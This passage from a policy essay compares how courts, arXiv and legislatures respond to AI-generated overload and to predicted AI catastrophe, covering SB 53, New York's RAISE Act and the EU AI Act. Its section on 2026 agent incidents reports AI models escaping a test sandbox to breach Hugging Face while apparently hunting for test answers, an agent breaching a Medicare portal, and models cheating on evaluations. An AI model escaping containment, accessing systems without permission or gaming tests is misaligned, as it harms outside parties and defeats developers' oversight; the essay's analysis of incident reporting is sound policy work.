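The $405 fee for filing a federal case, about twice the median fee in state courts, did not prevent the increase in filings. Federal courts cannot refuse to hear cases, and only Congress can add judges, but judges can discipline individuals. *Judges Warn That AI-Generated Lawslop Is Getting So Bad* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a Florida appeal court called a lawyer's motion frivolous and warned that she might face discipline. "Abusive AI filing clogs dockets and undermines the administration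 of justice," the judges wrote. They also found her prose incomprehensible, so they objected to quality as well as volume. The lawyer denied using AI to write court filings.

### German social courts

Germany's social courts hear disputes over welfare benefits, pensions and health insurance. Schmitz and colleagues report that some of these courts attributed a 55 percent rise in cases in 2025 largely to AI, and that some letters ran to more than 4,000 pages. The courts' own statistics show smaller increases in North Rhine-Westphalia (Justiz NRW, *Geschäftsentwicklung der Klagen vor den Sozialgerichten*, 2026), Hesse (Hessisches Landessozialgericht, *Die hessische Sozialgerichtsbarkeit 2025/2026*, 2026), and Berlin and Brandenburg (Sozialgerichtsbarkeit Brandenburg, 2026). The national figures for 2026 cover only cases against job centres, which pay benefits to people seeking work. Sell's *Zwischen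 Ebbe und Flut* (2026) takes them from two welfare groups and a lawyers' association.

| Place | What the figure counts | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some courts | Cases | 2025 | +55% |
| Hesse | New cases | 2025 | almost +20% |
| Berlin | New lawsuits and urgent applications | 2025 | about +16% |
| North Rhine-Westphalia | New lawsuits | 2025 | +9% |
| Brandenburg | New cases | 2025 | +9% |
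| All Germany, job centres only | New lawsuits | January–July 2026 | +19% |
| All Germany, job centres only | Urgent applications | January–July 2026 | +125% |

North Rhine-Westphalia had 66,308 new lawsuits in 2025, fewer than in any year from 2014 to 2021. Its backlog still grew by about 3,500, partly because judges completed 3,274 fewer lawsuits than in 2024. If they had completed as many as in 2024, the backlog would have barely grown. Longer filings could have slowed the judges down, which would be qualitative flooding, but staff shortages or time spent on urgent applications could also explain the drop.

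The surge is clearest in urgent applications, which ask a judge for a provisional decision before the main case ends. In Sozialgericht Duisburg's *Pressebericht 2025*, the court's president linked a jump in these applications largely to AI, though the court's backlog rose by only 4.4 percent and its cases got shorter. In September 2026, a court in northern Germany blamed AI-written applications when its urgent cases more than doubled, according to ntv's *KI-Anträge sorgen für Klagewelle am Sozialgericht* (2026).

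There are other explanations. The Hessian court pointed to the economy and the cost of living. The welfare group Sanktionsfrei says that job centres now decide more harshly, and the newspaper taz has reported on the stricter rules that replaced the previous basic benefit in 2026. People who lose their benefits have good reason to ask for an urgent ruling, whether or not they use a chatbot. They may also struggle to find a lawyer. A parliamentary question printed by the Bundestag gives figures of 1,619 specialists in social law and 11,314 in employment law. In the same document, the federal government says it has no concrete findings on a current rise in AI-written pleadings in other branches of the courts.

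In August 2026 the president of the Federal Social Court warned in taz of a blockade of the justice system, a complaint about volume, and criticized AI-produced pleadings "that lead to nothing", a complaint about quality. On 20 November the justice ministers of the German states also cited volume when they called for measures against AI-written urgent applications that were blocking the social courts. One possibility was a *Schutzgebühr*, or protective fee, which Walsroder Zeitung's *Sozialgerichte* (2026) described as planned. This non-binding proposal came about seven months after the legal press reported the courts' complaints in April.

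### Fees for information requests in Australia

Freedom-of-information laws let people request government documents. The Australian government considered bringing back application fees after officials pointed to what Schmitz and colleagues call "a wave of AI-generated submissions". The officials' reason was the volume of requests, while opponents objected on principle. The headline of a 2025 Guardian report, which the researchers cite, quotes critics who called the changes "undemocratic" and accused the government of an "addiction to secrecy". Their objection would apply regardless of the number of requests, because a fee also burdens a person who makes only one.

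The fees are poor evidence of a quick response to overload. Schmitz and colleagues mostly describe them as something the government considered, and a fee under consideration is not a binding act and cannot have reduced the number of requests. In one passage they list "re-introducing" the fees among responses that appear effective, but they also write that they did not try to measure whether any response worked.

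British agencies had less need of a new law. Local Government Lawyer's *Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services with AI generated communications* explains that existing legislation already has a cost limit and lets agencies refuse vexatious or repeated requests. Nobody wrote these rules with AI in mind, and under the regulator's guidance, agencies judge whether a request is vexatious by its burden, motive and value, not by how it was produced. Officials can therefore apply the rules without deciding whether a chatbot wrote the request, which is a considerable advantage because AI detectors are so unreliable. The powers do not prevent strain, however. In November 2026 TechRadar's *Everyone's got a free lawyer* reported that British public bodies were receiving more and longer complaints with no extra budget.

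### arXiv's limit of two papers a month

Publishers can stop accepting submissions. In February 2023 the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* received five times its usual number, and Shah and Levy recount that it temporarily stopped accepting any. The arXiv, a free online archive where scientists post papers before peer review, has taken several smaller steps. Its volunteer moderators check each paper for basic standards. Monthly submissions roughly doubled in two years, from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 papers led to almost 9,000 requests for help, or more than one for every five papers.

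| Date | New rule at arXiv | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | No more review articles or position papers in computer science without prior peer review | Quality |
| January 2026 | New authors need an endorsement from an established one | Control over who submits |
| May 2026 | A one-year ban for submitting unchecked AI output | Quality |
| October 2026 | Two submissions a month for each submitter, and three active at once | Volume, quality and fairness |

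The ban requires "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", according to arXiv's scientific director, quoted in CERN Courier (2026). An invented reference would count. The complaint is about quality, and one such paper is enough to trigger the ban.

arXiv's justification for limiting submissions is more mixed. Boboris (2026) announced the limit in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explaining that before AI there had been a "practical limit" to how fast people could write papers, and called the new rule a stopgap. Gault (2026) reported that arXiv also complained of "thin papers of narrow scope". Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its editorial advisory council, added that a few authors were taking up a disproportionate share of the moderators' time, which was "unfair to authors who continue to submit quality papers". The unfairness he described was a delay of days or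 weeks that more moderators would remove, so his complaint was about capacity. arXiv was not objecting to AI on principle, since its policy allows authors to use AI if they disclose it.

Submissions rose again in October, the first month of the limit, to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4.4 percent more than in September. The limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so co-authors can take turns, as the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) predicted. A group of five can still submit ten papers a month. Submissions might have risen faster without the limit, so one month's figures do not show that it failed. The limit may also have spread the moderators' work more evenly, which was one of its aims.

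## Warnings about advanced AI and the rules that followed

arXiv could wait until its moderators were overworked before it limited submissions. Many people who build or study AI fear harms that would leave no time for this. An advanced system might escape its developers' control, or help somebody kill a large number of people. These are predicted safety harms. Adding capacity to a shared system would not prevent them, and the complaint would end if the technology became reliably safe, so it is not a principled objection either. Some people do object on principle to building machines that outperform humans, however safe, but none of the duties described below rests on that objection.

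In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine cleverer than any person would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Warnings like this reached a much wider public on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit organisation, published a one-sentence statement. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compares the danger to pandemics and nuclear war (*AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had won computing's highest prize for work on which modern AI depends. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who ran two of the companies building the systems, also signed.

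They proposed no rule. An official who wanted to act on the sentence would have had to decide which systems it covered, what their developers should do and how to check that they had done it.

### The bill California's governor rejected

State senator Scott Wiener offered answers to those questions in February 2024 with a bill, SB 1047. It mainly covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations to train and cost more than $100 million to train. Ten thousand chips, each performing a million billion operations a second, would need about 116 days to reach that number of operations.

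According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the vetoed bill would have required developers to write protocols for preventing catastrophes, submit their safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to turn off the models they controlled. The attorney general could have held them liable if a model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle the subject. Elon Musk supported it, and Anthropic thought the amended version would probably do more good than harm.

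The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to two things. The bill regulated models by size, which he argued could give the public a false sense of security because small, specialised models might be just as dangerous. It would also hold large models to strict standards even when they did something trivial. His other objection was that California should base its rules on evidence about what AI systems could do and how their abilities were developing. He noted that he had signed more than a dozen bills in the previous 30 days on "specific, known risks posed by AI".

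That contrast supports part of the reasoning behind the claim about capacity, because Governor Newsom approved rules on harms that people could already see and rejected one on a harm they could only predict. But he also wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur". He accepted that the state should act early and objected to how this rule would do so.

His objection to size was reasonable up to a point, because training computation is a crude sign of danger. But a developer knows how much computation it used and an official can check the figure against records, whereas in 2024 experts had no agreed way to measure how dangerous a model was.

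### What California and New York enacted

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. In June 2025 they recommended that developers disclose more about their models and report serious incidents. Wiener put similar ideas into a new bill, SB 53. The California Legislature's analysis lists its sponsors as Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project, and the first two had also backed SB 1047. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

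The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* describes what SB 53 requires of developers. They must publish a framework that explains how they judge and reduce catastrophic risks, review it every year, and publish a report with each new advanced model. Every three months, they must send the state a summary of the risks from using their own models internally. The law prohibits them from lying about any of this and protects employees who report violations.

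SB 53 dropped SB 1047's shutdown requirement and broad liability. It kept the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which Newsom had criticised most, but added a revenue test for the heavier duties. No major loss-of-control incident had occurred in the intervening year, so the main difference was how much the law required of the companies. Anthropic endorsed the new bill. As with the 1991 limits on automated calls, legislators had more success when the strongest firms had little to lose.

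New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December. She objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and signed only after legislators agreed to change it. The amendments of early 2026 brought the act close to California's law. The New York act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

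### From a worry to a deadline

SB 53's duty to report a *critical safety incident* shows how legislators turned the fear of extinction into a requirement that officials can check.

1. **Worry.** An AI system might escape control or enable mass harm.
2. **Definition.** The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must do this in one of several listed ways, such as helping to make a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.
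3. **Threshold.** The duty applies to a developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.
4. **Report.** The developer must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about any of four kinds of incident. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* summarises them as tampering with a model that causes serious harm, a catastrophic risk that materialises, a loss of control that causes injury or major damage, and a model that deliberately evades its developer's safeguards.
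5. **Deadline.** The report is due within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.
6. **Penalty.** The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation from a developer with yearly revenue above $500 million.

Officials can check the later steps fairly easily because they involve a count of operations, a date and a company's accounts. But one missed report would cost a developer just above the revenue threshold at most 0.2 percent of its yearly revenue, and the largest companies a far smaller share. The penalty would probably matter to these companies mainly because of the publicity.

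The rules also address a much narrower worry than the 2023 statement. That statement gives reason to report signs of danger long before anybody dies, but most of the reportable incidents involve harm that has already happened.

### The European duties

The European Union's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, more than a year before SB 53. Its strictest rules for *general-purpose models*, which can do a wide range of tasks, apply to those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents.

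Those duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them with fines until 2 August 2026. The reporting duty, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires developers to "keep track of, document and report" relevant information about serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. The Commission has published a template for these reports. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only the EU and China had mandated such reporting for general-purpose AI by July 2025.

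| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | The same | Presumed above 10<sup>25</sup> operations |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | State authorities | AI Office |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3 percent of yearly sales |
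| Enforceable from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2026 |

The European maximum is $300 million for a company with yearly sales of $10 billion. The New York figures come from Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*, which also says that private citizens cannot sue under the Act.

All three legislatures acted on a forecast, before any AI system had caused a major loss-of-control incident. This counts against the claim that institutions respond to overload first, or at least against the explanation that legislators need a harm they can see and count. The first of the three laws took effect 14 months after the extinction statement, and California's governor signed that state's law 28 months after it. By comparison, Congress took about two and a half years to respond to the spam surge that began around 2001.

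The response took nearly 60 years if counted from Good's warning. The statement may have done little to bring about the European rules, since two committees of the European Parliament had voted for duties on such models on 11 May 2023, 19 days before it appeared. The American laws mostly require companies to publish and report information, so they stopped no company from building or selling a model.

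The European Act also addresses principled objections by banning some uses of AI outright, including "social scoring", in which an organisation rates people by their behaviour and then treats them badly in unrelated matters. These bans are based on dignity and equality, not overload. They took effect in February 2025, six months before the duties for general-purpose models.

### The agent incidents of 2026

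In June 2026, an OpenAI *agent* (a system that carries out tasks on its own) breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to the November 2026 Information Age article *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

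The better-documented case came in July, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The models got out and compromised part of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. They were apparently looking for the answers to the test, and nobody seems to have told them to do this. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and five days later OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

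Other companies reported similar incidents. By the end of September, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got into outside systems without permission, and Meta had reported an incident of its own (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

These incidents were much smaller than the catastrophes in the 2023 statement, but the new reporting laws seemed designed for them, since AI systems had left the environments where their developers had put them and harmed outsiders. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) applied the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which define a critical safety incident in identical terms, to the Hugging Face breach.

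Three of the four categories require actual harm such as bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. The fourth covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its own developer to get round the developer's controls. It has further conditions:

- The deception must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. The breach probably met this condition, because OpenAI was testing hacking skills in a closed environment and had not planned an attack on a real company.
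- The incident must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. This is the hardest condition to meet, since one breach with limited losses is a long way from mass injury.

It was also unclear whether the models had deceived OpenAI or had simply used every available means to solve the task. Arnold and Llerena conclude that the state laws arguably did not require a report, and that a report would have needed little more than a date and a short description.

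They argue that the laws require developers to share information too late. The duty begins only once a developer knows whether an incident shows deception or greater risk, which it can't tell until someone has investigated. They would require reports of events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in dangerous fields, or expose a security failure, whether or not anyone is harmed. Agencies would refine this list by regulation as they learn more. To limit the burden, developers could report most events periodically and only the most severe ones quickly.

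The breach also shows a drawback of legislating early. Legislators who write a reporting duty before the first incident have to guess what that incident will look like. Those in three states made the same guess, and it was probably wrong. This gives some support to Newsom's demand for evidence in 2024, though a state can easily correct such a mistake by widening the duty.

European law seems to have worked better here. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the Hugging Face breach was reportable under the AI Act, although similar incidents in future may not be. OpenAI told the AI Office about the breach.

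### What governments did next

On 31 July, senior Commission officials responded to the breaches by telling reporters that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026). Two days later, the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. That power was not a response to the breaches, because European legislators had fixed the enforcement date in 2024.

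On 29 September, 70 days after OpenAI's announcement, President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. Mascellino describes four layers of control in the accord. Companies should monitor their models during training and use, and make sure the models don't hack into other systems. An internal team should check that the controls work, an outside auditor should check them again, and an independent board committee should receive the reports.

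The accord created no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and thought AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) summed up his message in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". According to the text, governments might eventually turn the measures into law.

The accord had no dates at first. A White House task force adopted its charter in October, according to Gold (2026) in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, and met the companies on 3 December. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, lists the resulting deadlines. Each company is to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have a board committee review their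 compliance by the same day. But Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet the hiring deadline by signing a contract on 31 December, before any auditing has been done.

*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the European AI Office used the Commission's new powers to send OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information, after finding the documents they had handed over voluntarily insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told a scientific panel on 9 October that the requests covered, among other things, whether models ran in environments they could not break out of. The companies had to answer because the Act lets the Commission fine a company that withholds information. The requests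 did not make them change how they test models.

In early December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that these could open that month or be delayed until January. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that a spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

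The companies may have a strong defence, because the Act exempts research activities and the breaches happened during testing. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the exemption applies, the Commission could act on a model after its release but not during testing, when these models escaped.

| Date | Step | Binding? |
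|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | EU AI Act enters into force | Yes, in stages |
| September 2025 | California's SB 53 | Yes |
| December 2025 | New York's RAISE Act | Yes, from 2027 |
| **July 2026** | **OpenAI and Hugging Face disclose the breach** | |
| August 2026 | Commission can enforce the general-purpose rules | Yes, on a date set in 2024 |
| September 2026 | White House accord | No |
| October 2026 | Commission requests information | Companies must answer |
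| December 2026 | Deadlines for auditors and safety teams | No |
| December 2026 or later | Commission opens formal investigations | Planned |

The flash crash of 2010 produced a binding rule in 35 days. The table shows almost the reverse pattern for 2026, when legislators had passed the binding rules before the failures and the American government responded to them with voluntary measures. By early December, more than four months after OpenAI's announcement, neither the White House nor the Commission had imposed a new binding rule on AI agents that break out of tests.

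The comparison only weakly supports the claim about capacity. The Hugging Face breach overloaded nothing and did bring a slower, softer response than the crash, but it also cost far less money. European regulators already had rules to apply, and an administration that opposed new AI regulation would probably have preferred a voluntary accord whatever the kind of harm.

### Who should write the rules

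Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, on 11 December 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. The order directs federal agencies to challenge state laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) explains. The order also directs the Justice Department to form a task force to sue states.

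An executive order can't override state law by itself. That takes a court ruling or an act of Congress, such as the CAN-SPAM Act, which displaced most state spam laws. Congress had shown little support for overriding state AI laws in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on them from a budget bill.

Supporters of preemption argue that AI companies sell the same model everywhere, so each state's rules affect people in all the others. The order warns of "50 discordant" standards. Small companies would find these hardest to follow, and a few large states could set policy for a country that never voted for it. Supporters also cite national security. Arnold and Llerena, who favour stronger reporting, accept that states often lack the money, expertise and political legitimacy to handle national security risks, and that reports do little good in a state agency with little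 authority.

Opponents reply that a national standard must exist before it can replace state laws. Newsom wrote in 2024 that a California-only approach might well be justified, "especially absent federal action by Congress". If the courts struck down the state laws, the main federal measure on escaped models would be an accord with no legal force. Coyne draws a similar warning from the history of CAN-SPAM.

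The state laws on advanced models don't yet seem to conflict much. Three states share a definition of the incidents that developers must report, and New York amended its Act to match California's more closely. The clearest difference is the reporting deadline. An alert from the law firm Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, contrasts New York's 72 hours with California's 15 days and calls the result another unique state standard. A developer can satisfy both by reporting within 72 hours. It would have a serious problem if one state required something that another prohibited. Concern about what 50 legislatures might do is therefore a stronger argument for preemption than what these states have done.

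### Visible effects and harms that nobody can undo

The history of these laws has revived a general argument about what rules should cover. One view is that governments should regulate observable effects and leave broader fears alone. An official can count calls, measure a delay or establish that a model entered someone's network. A court can review the finding, and the company knows in advance what it must avoid. Such rules also tend to still apply when technology changes. The FCC could apply a 1991 law to AI-voice calls because Congress had described what a recipient hears, and an agency can limit a flood of AI text without proving that AI wrote it.

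Fears are much harder to put into a statute. The fourth category in the state laws depends on whether a model was deceptive and whether catastrophic risk increased, and experts would dispute both even with all the evidence. Broad fears can also justify almost any restriction, including ones that protect established companies from competitors, and some feared harms never occur.

The reply is that this method depends on getting a warning. An overloaded office gets one from its growing backlog, while it can still hire staff. A harm that kills everyone, or that places an AI system permanently beyond human control, might have no clear effects until it was too late to respond.

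Ten years without an irreversible catastrophe would give the public almost no help in deciding between two experts whose estimates of the risk differ tenfold. Suppose one expert thinks the chance of a catastrophe is 1 percent a year and the other thinks it is 0.1 percent. If the first is right, there is about a 90 percent chance that ten years will pass without one (0.99<sup>10</sup>). If the second is right, the chance is about 99 percent (0.999<sup>10</sup>).

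The 2026 incidents weaken this reply somewhat, because they show that escapes can happen on a small scale first. Arnold and Llerena cite an earlier sign from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, which reported a few months before the breach that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. If dangerous failures usually have harmless versions first, governments can regulate in response to those instead of relying on forecasts. Nobody knows whether this is the case. A more capable system might hide its attempts until one succeeded, and a biological weapon might work the first time.

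Small failures also help only if officials hear about them. Hugging Face noticed its own breach, and OpenAI chose to explain it. Australia's government learned of the Medicare breach about three months late, although its effects were observable all along. Even someone who distrusts broad fears has a strong reason to support mandatory early reports, because without them officials can act only on the effects that a company or its victims decide to reveal.

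## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table ranks the cases from fastest to slowest response and shows the starting point used to measure each one. For telephone calls, it lists only federal rules because the earlier state laws could not stop calls from other states.

| Case | Main complaint | Triggering event | First binding act | Response time | Did it work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
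| Human cloning | Immorality, danger to the child | News of Dolly, February 1997 | US funding ban | 9 days from the news | It had no project to stop |
| Grok's sexual images | No consent | Images on X, late December 2025 | Indonesia blocks Grok | About 2 weeks from the first images | X tightened its limits |
| Cloned voices in calls | Deceiving voters | Fake Biden calls, January 2024 | FCC ruling | 17 days from the first press report | Unclear |
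| Flash crash | Stalled market, threatened losses | Crash of 6 May 2010 | Pauses for single shares | 35 days from the crash | Partly; price bands replaced them |
| Sexual deepfakes | No consent | Press report, December 2017 | Reddit's ban | 58 days from the report (US federal law: 7½ years) | Little; the videos moved elsewhere |
| Messages to exchanges | Load on computers | None | Exchanges' charges, 2012 | A few months from the SEC chairwoman's remarks | No |
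| Spam sent to CompuServe | Load on servers, lost customers | None | Court order, 1996 | About 1 year from CompuServe's demand | Against one sender |
| Spam in the EU | Privacy, cost | None | Opt-in directive, 2002 | About 1 year from the surge in spam | Little against hidden senders |
| Advanced AI | Predicted catastrophe | Extinction statement, May 2023 | EU AI Act | 14 months from the statement | Too early to tell |
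| Calls with false numbers | Nuisance, fraud, blocked hospital lines | Calls to Tufts, April 2018 | TRACED Act | 20 months from the Tufts calls | No clear fall in calls |
| AI-written papers at arXiv | Moderators' workload | None | Two papers a month | About 2 years, in which submissions doubled | Submissions rose in the first month |
| Spam in the US | Volume, deception | None | CAN-SPAM Act | About 2½ years from the surge | Little; most spam broke the rules |
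| Junk faxes | Cost, blocked machines | None | Connecticut's ban, 1989 | About 3 years from the market's take-off | Partly; some still arrive |
| Live sales calls | Intrusion on the home | None | Company do-not-call lists, 1992 | 12 years from the FCC's first review | No; the 2003 national list did better |
| Blinding lasers | Cruelty | None | Treaty protocol, in force 1998 | 12 years from the first proposal | It came before wide use |
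| AI-written claims in German courts | Judges' workload | None | None yet | Over 7 months so far, from press reports | Not applicable |
| Flash orders | Unequal information | Schumer's letter, July 2009 | None | Never | Exchanges stopped voluntarily |
| Autonomous weapons | Machines deciding to kill | None | No international rule | Over 13 years so far, from the campaign's start | Not applicable |

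Four of the five responses that came within two months answered principled objections. The fifth, the trading pauses after the flash crash, answered a threat of heavy losses as well as a stalled market. Where overload played a large part, a binding act usually followed between a few months and three years later. Principled objections led to one within days, after a decade or more, or not at all. Judging by these dates, the fastest action comes in response to principled objections, but people who complain of overload seldom wait as long as those whose principled objections are answered last or never.

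The cases' starting points differ too much for small differences in speed to matter. Speed had little to do with success. Clinton's order on cloning took nine days and disrupted nothing, while the national do-not-call list came 23 years after the FCC's first review and sharply reduced calls from sellers who obeyed the law.

Six explanations might account for the pattern, and each fits some of the cases and fails in others.

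### Who bears the load, and whether anyone can count it

The institution that makes a rule may itself be overloaded. arXiv fits this explanation, since its moderators were short of time and it could change its own policy. Judges have done something similar through the *economic loss rule*, under which American courts generally reject claims for financial loss that does not follow from injury to a person or damage to property, even when the loss is real. McKenna and Hartzog write that defenders of the rule usually argue that such claims would otherwise become unmanageable for defendants and even for the courts.

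The German social courts are an exception to this pattern. The judges who read the AI-written applications cannot introduce a fee, and the ministers who want one do not have to deal with the workload. Overload seems to speed up a response only when the overloaded institution has the power to turn work away.

Overload can also be measured, which gives officials figures to put in a statute or a press release. The best example is the CAN-SPAM Act, whose findings open with spam's growing share of all email. McKenna and Hartzog quote the law professor Margot Kaminski, who argues that risk-based regulation tends to hide harms that are hard to quantify, along with the marginalised people who often suffer them.

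The fax ban does not fit this pattern, because its supporters had few figures and the Eighth Circuit did not require them. Numbers can also support a principled objection, as the number of registrations for the do-not-call list did.

### What courts will accept

American judges look for a concrete injury, which is easier to describe when a machine is overloaded than when a person feels wronged. This is largely why CompuServe won its case against a spammer and Intel lost its case against Hamidi. According to McKenna and Hartzog, regulators around the world also hesitate to restrict facial recognition unless they can point to an individual harm such as distress or financial loss.

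Judges are also more willing to uphold a content-neutral rule, which limits how, when or how much people communicate, regardless of what they say. In *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989), the US Supreme Court upheld New York City's rule controlling the sound volume at concerts in Central Park. The city had to show that the rule was narrowly aimed at a legitimate purpose, but not that it was the least restrictive rule that would have worked. A government can seek the same treatment for a limit on how much people communicate.

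The do-not-call list counts against this explanation. The Tenth Circuit upheld it even though it was not content-neutral and the government had not claimed that any phone line was overloaded. Courts' preferences do more to explain which rules survive than which rules are adopted first.

### Tools already at hand

A regulator facing overload can often impose a pause, a cap or a fee without deciding whether the activity is wrong, as the SEC did with its trading pauses after the flash crash.

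Email postage is an exception, because the tool was simple and the idea still failed. The exchanges' message charges were easy to introduce but had a different weakness, as they were so small that traders ignored them.

The explanation works better if "tool" includes any power an official already holds. Clinton controlled the federal research budget, Indonesia already blocked websites for pornography, Reddit could close its own forums, and the FCC had a statute that mentioned artificial voices. These four responses came within two months, and none of the powers concerned volume. Existing authority therefore explains the top of the table better than the kind of complaint does. Autonomous weapons are a partial exception, because states already had a treaty forum but any one state could block its decisions.

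### When the people harmed are organised

Overload often falls on a few businesses that can afford lawyers. The economist Mancur Olson explained why this matters in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He argued that people with a shared interest will not necessarily act together to pursue it. If a campaign succeeds, everyone in the group benefits, including those who did nothing, so a self-interested member of a large group has little reason to help. Members will help only if they are forced to or receive a separate benefit that those who do nothing do not get. Small groups can manage without either, because each member gains enough to make some effort worthwhile.

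Suppose a rule would cost each of 20 firms $5 million a year and be worth $20 a year to each of 10 million households. Together, the households would gain $200 million a year and the firms would lose $100 million. A firm that spends $200,000 on lobbying and lowers the rule's chances by ten percentage points saves $500,000 a year on average. A household that donates $20 to support the rule would have no noticeable effect on the outcome.

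Olson supported the theory by noting that 153 of the 421 trade associations in the American metal products industry had fewer than 20 members. In a later dictionary entry, *Collective Action*, Olson (2008) added that there is no major country where most consumers belong to an organisation that works mainly for consumers. The political scientist Melnick sets out the corollary that lawmakers will hear too little from people who want clean air, because each of them gains only a little, while the costs fall on a few companies.

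The Harvard political scientist James Q. Wilson thought politics was less uniform than this. He sent students to study how government agencies worked, partly to test the theory that industries "capture" their regulators, according to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*, a web page on the resulting book. The book's last chapter sorts policies by whether their costs fall on a few people or many, and whether their benefits fall on a few or many. *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples*, a Stanford teaching page, gives an example of each combination.

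| Costs fall on | Benefits go to | Wilson's name for the politics | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few | A few | Interest-group | Telecommunications |
| A few | Many | Entrepreneurial | Closing tax loopholes |
| Many | A few | Client | Work on rivers and harbours |
| Many | Many | Majoritarian | Increases in welfare |

CompuServe's lawsuit fits the organised-interests explanation. One company bore the cost of the spam and could recover it only by acting itself. A company in that position can also help people who could not organise on their own. Wansley argues in the Administrative Law Review that when powerful groups oppose a public-interest rule, its supporters sometimes do best to "fight fire with fire" and recruit other private interests. Email users had such allies in their providers, but the marketers were organised too, and the CAN-SPAM Act gave both sides something.

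The do-not-call list is the clearest exception. It benefited millions of homes at the expense of one industry, yet the House backed it almost unanimously. Wilson's scheme includes such victories, which he called entrepreneurial because somebody has to take up the cause of an unorganised public.

Olson's idea of a separate benefit helps explain how that happened. Registering a number stopped calls only to that number, so nobody could leave the effort to the neighbours. The FTC had offered millions of people a private reason to sign up, and their registrations then served as a petition. Olson describes a similar accident with American farmers. From 1914 the federal government helped pay for local agents who taught better farming methods, and many states required a county to form a farmers' association before it could have an agent. Members got the agent's help first. The associations became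 the American Farm Bureau Federation, which had 466,000 members by 1921 and grew into a powerful lobby. When the agents had to serve other farmers more equally, membership fell to 163,000 by 1933.

### Events that open a window

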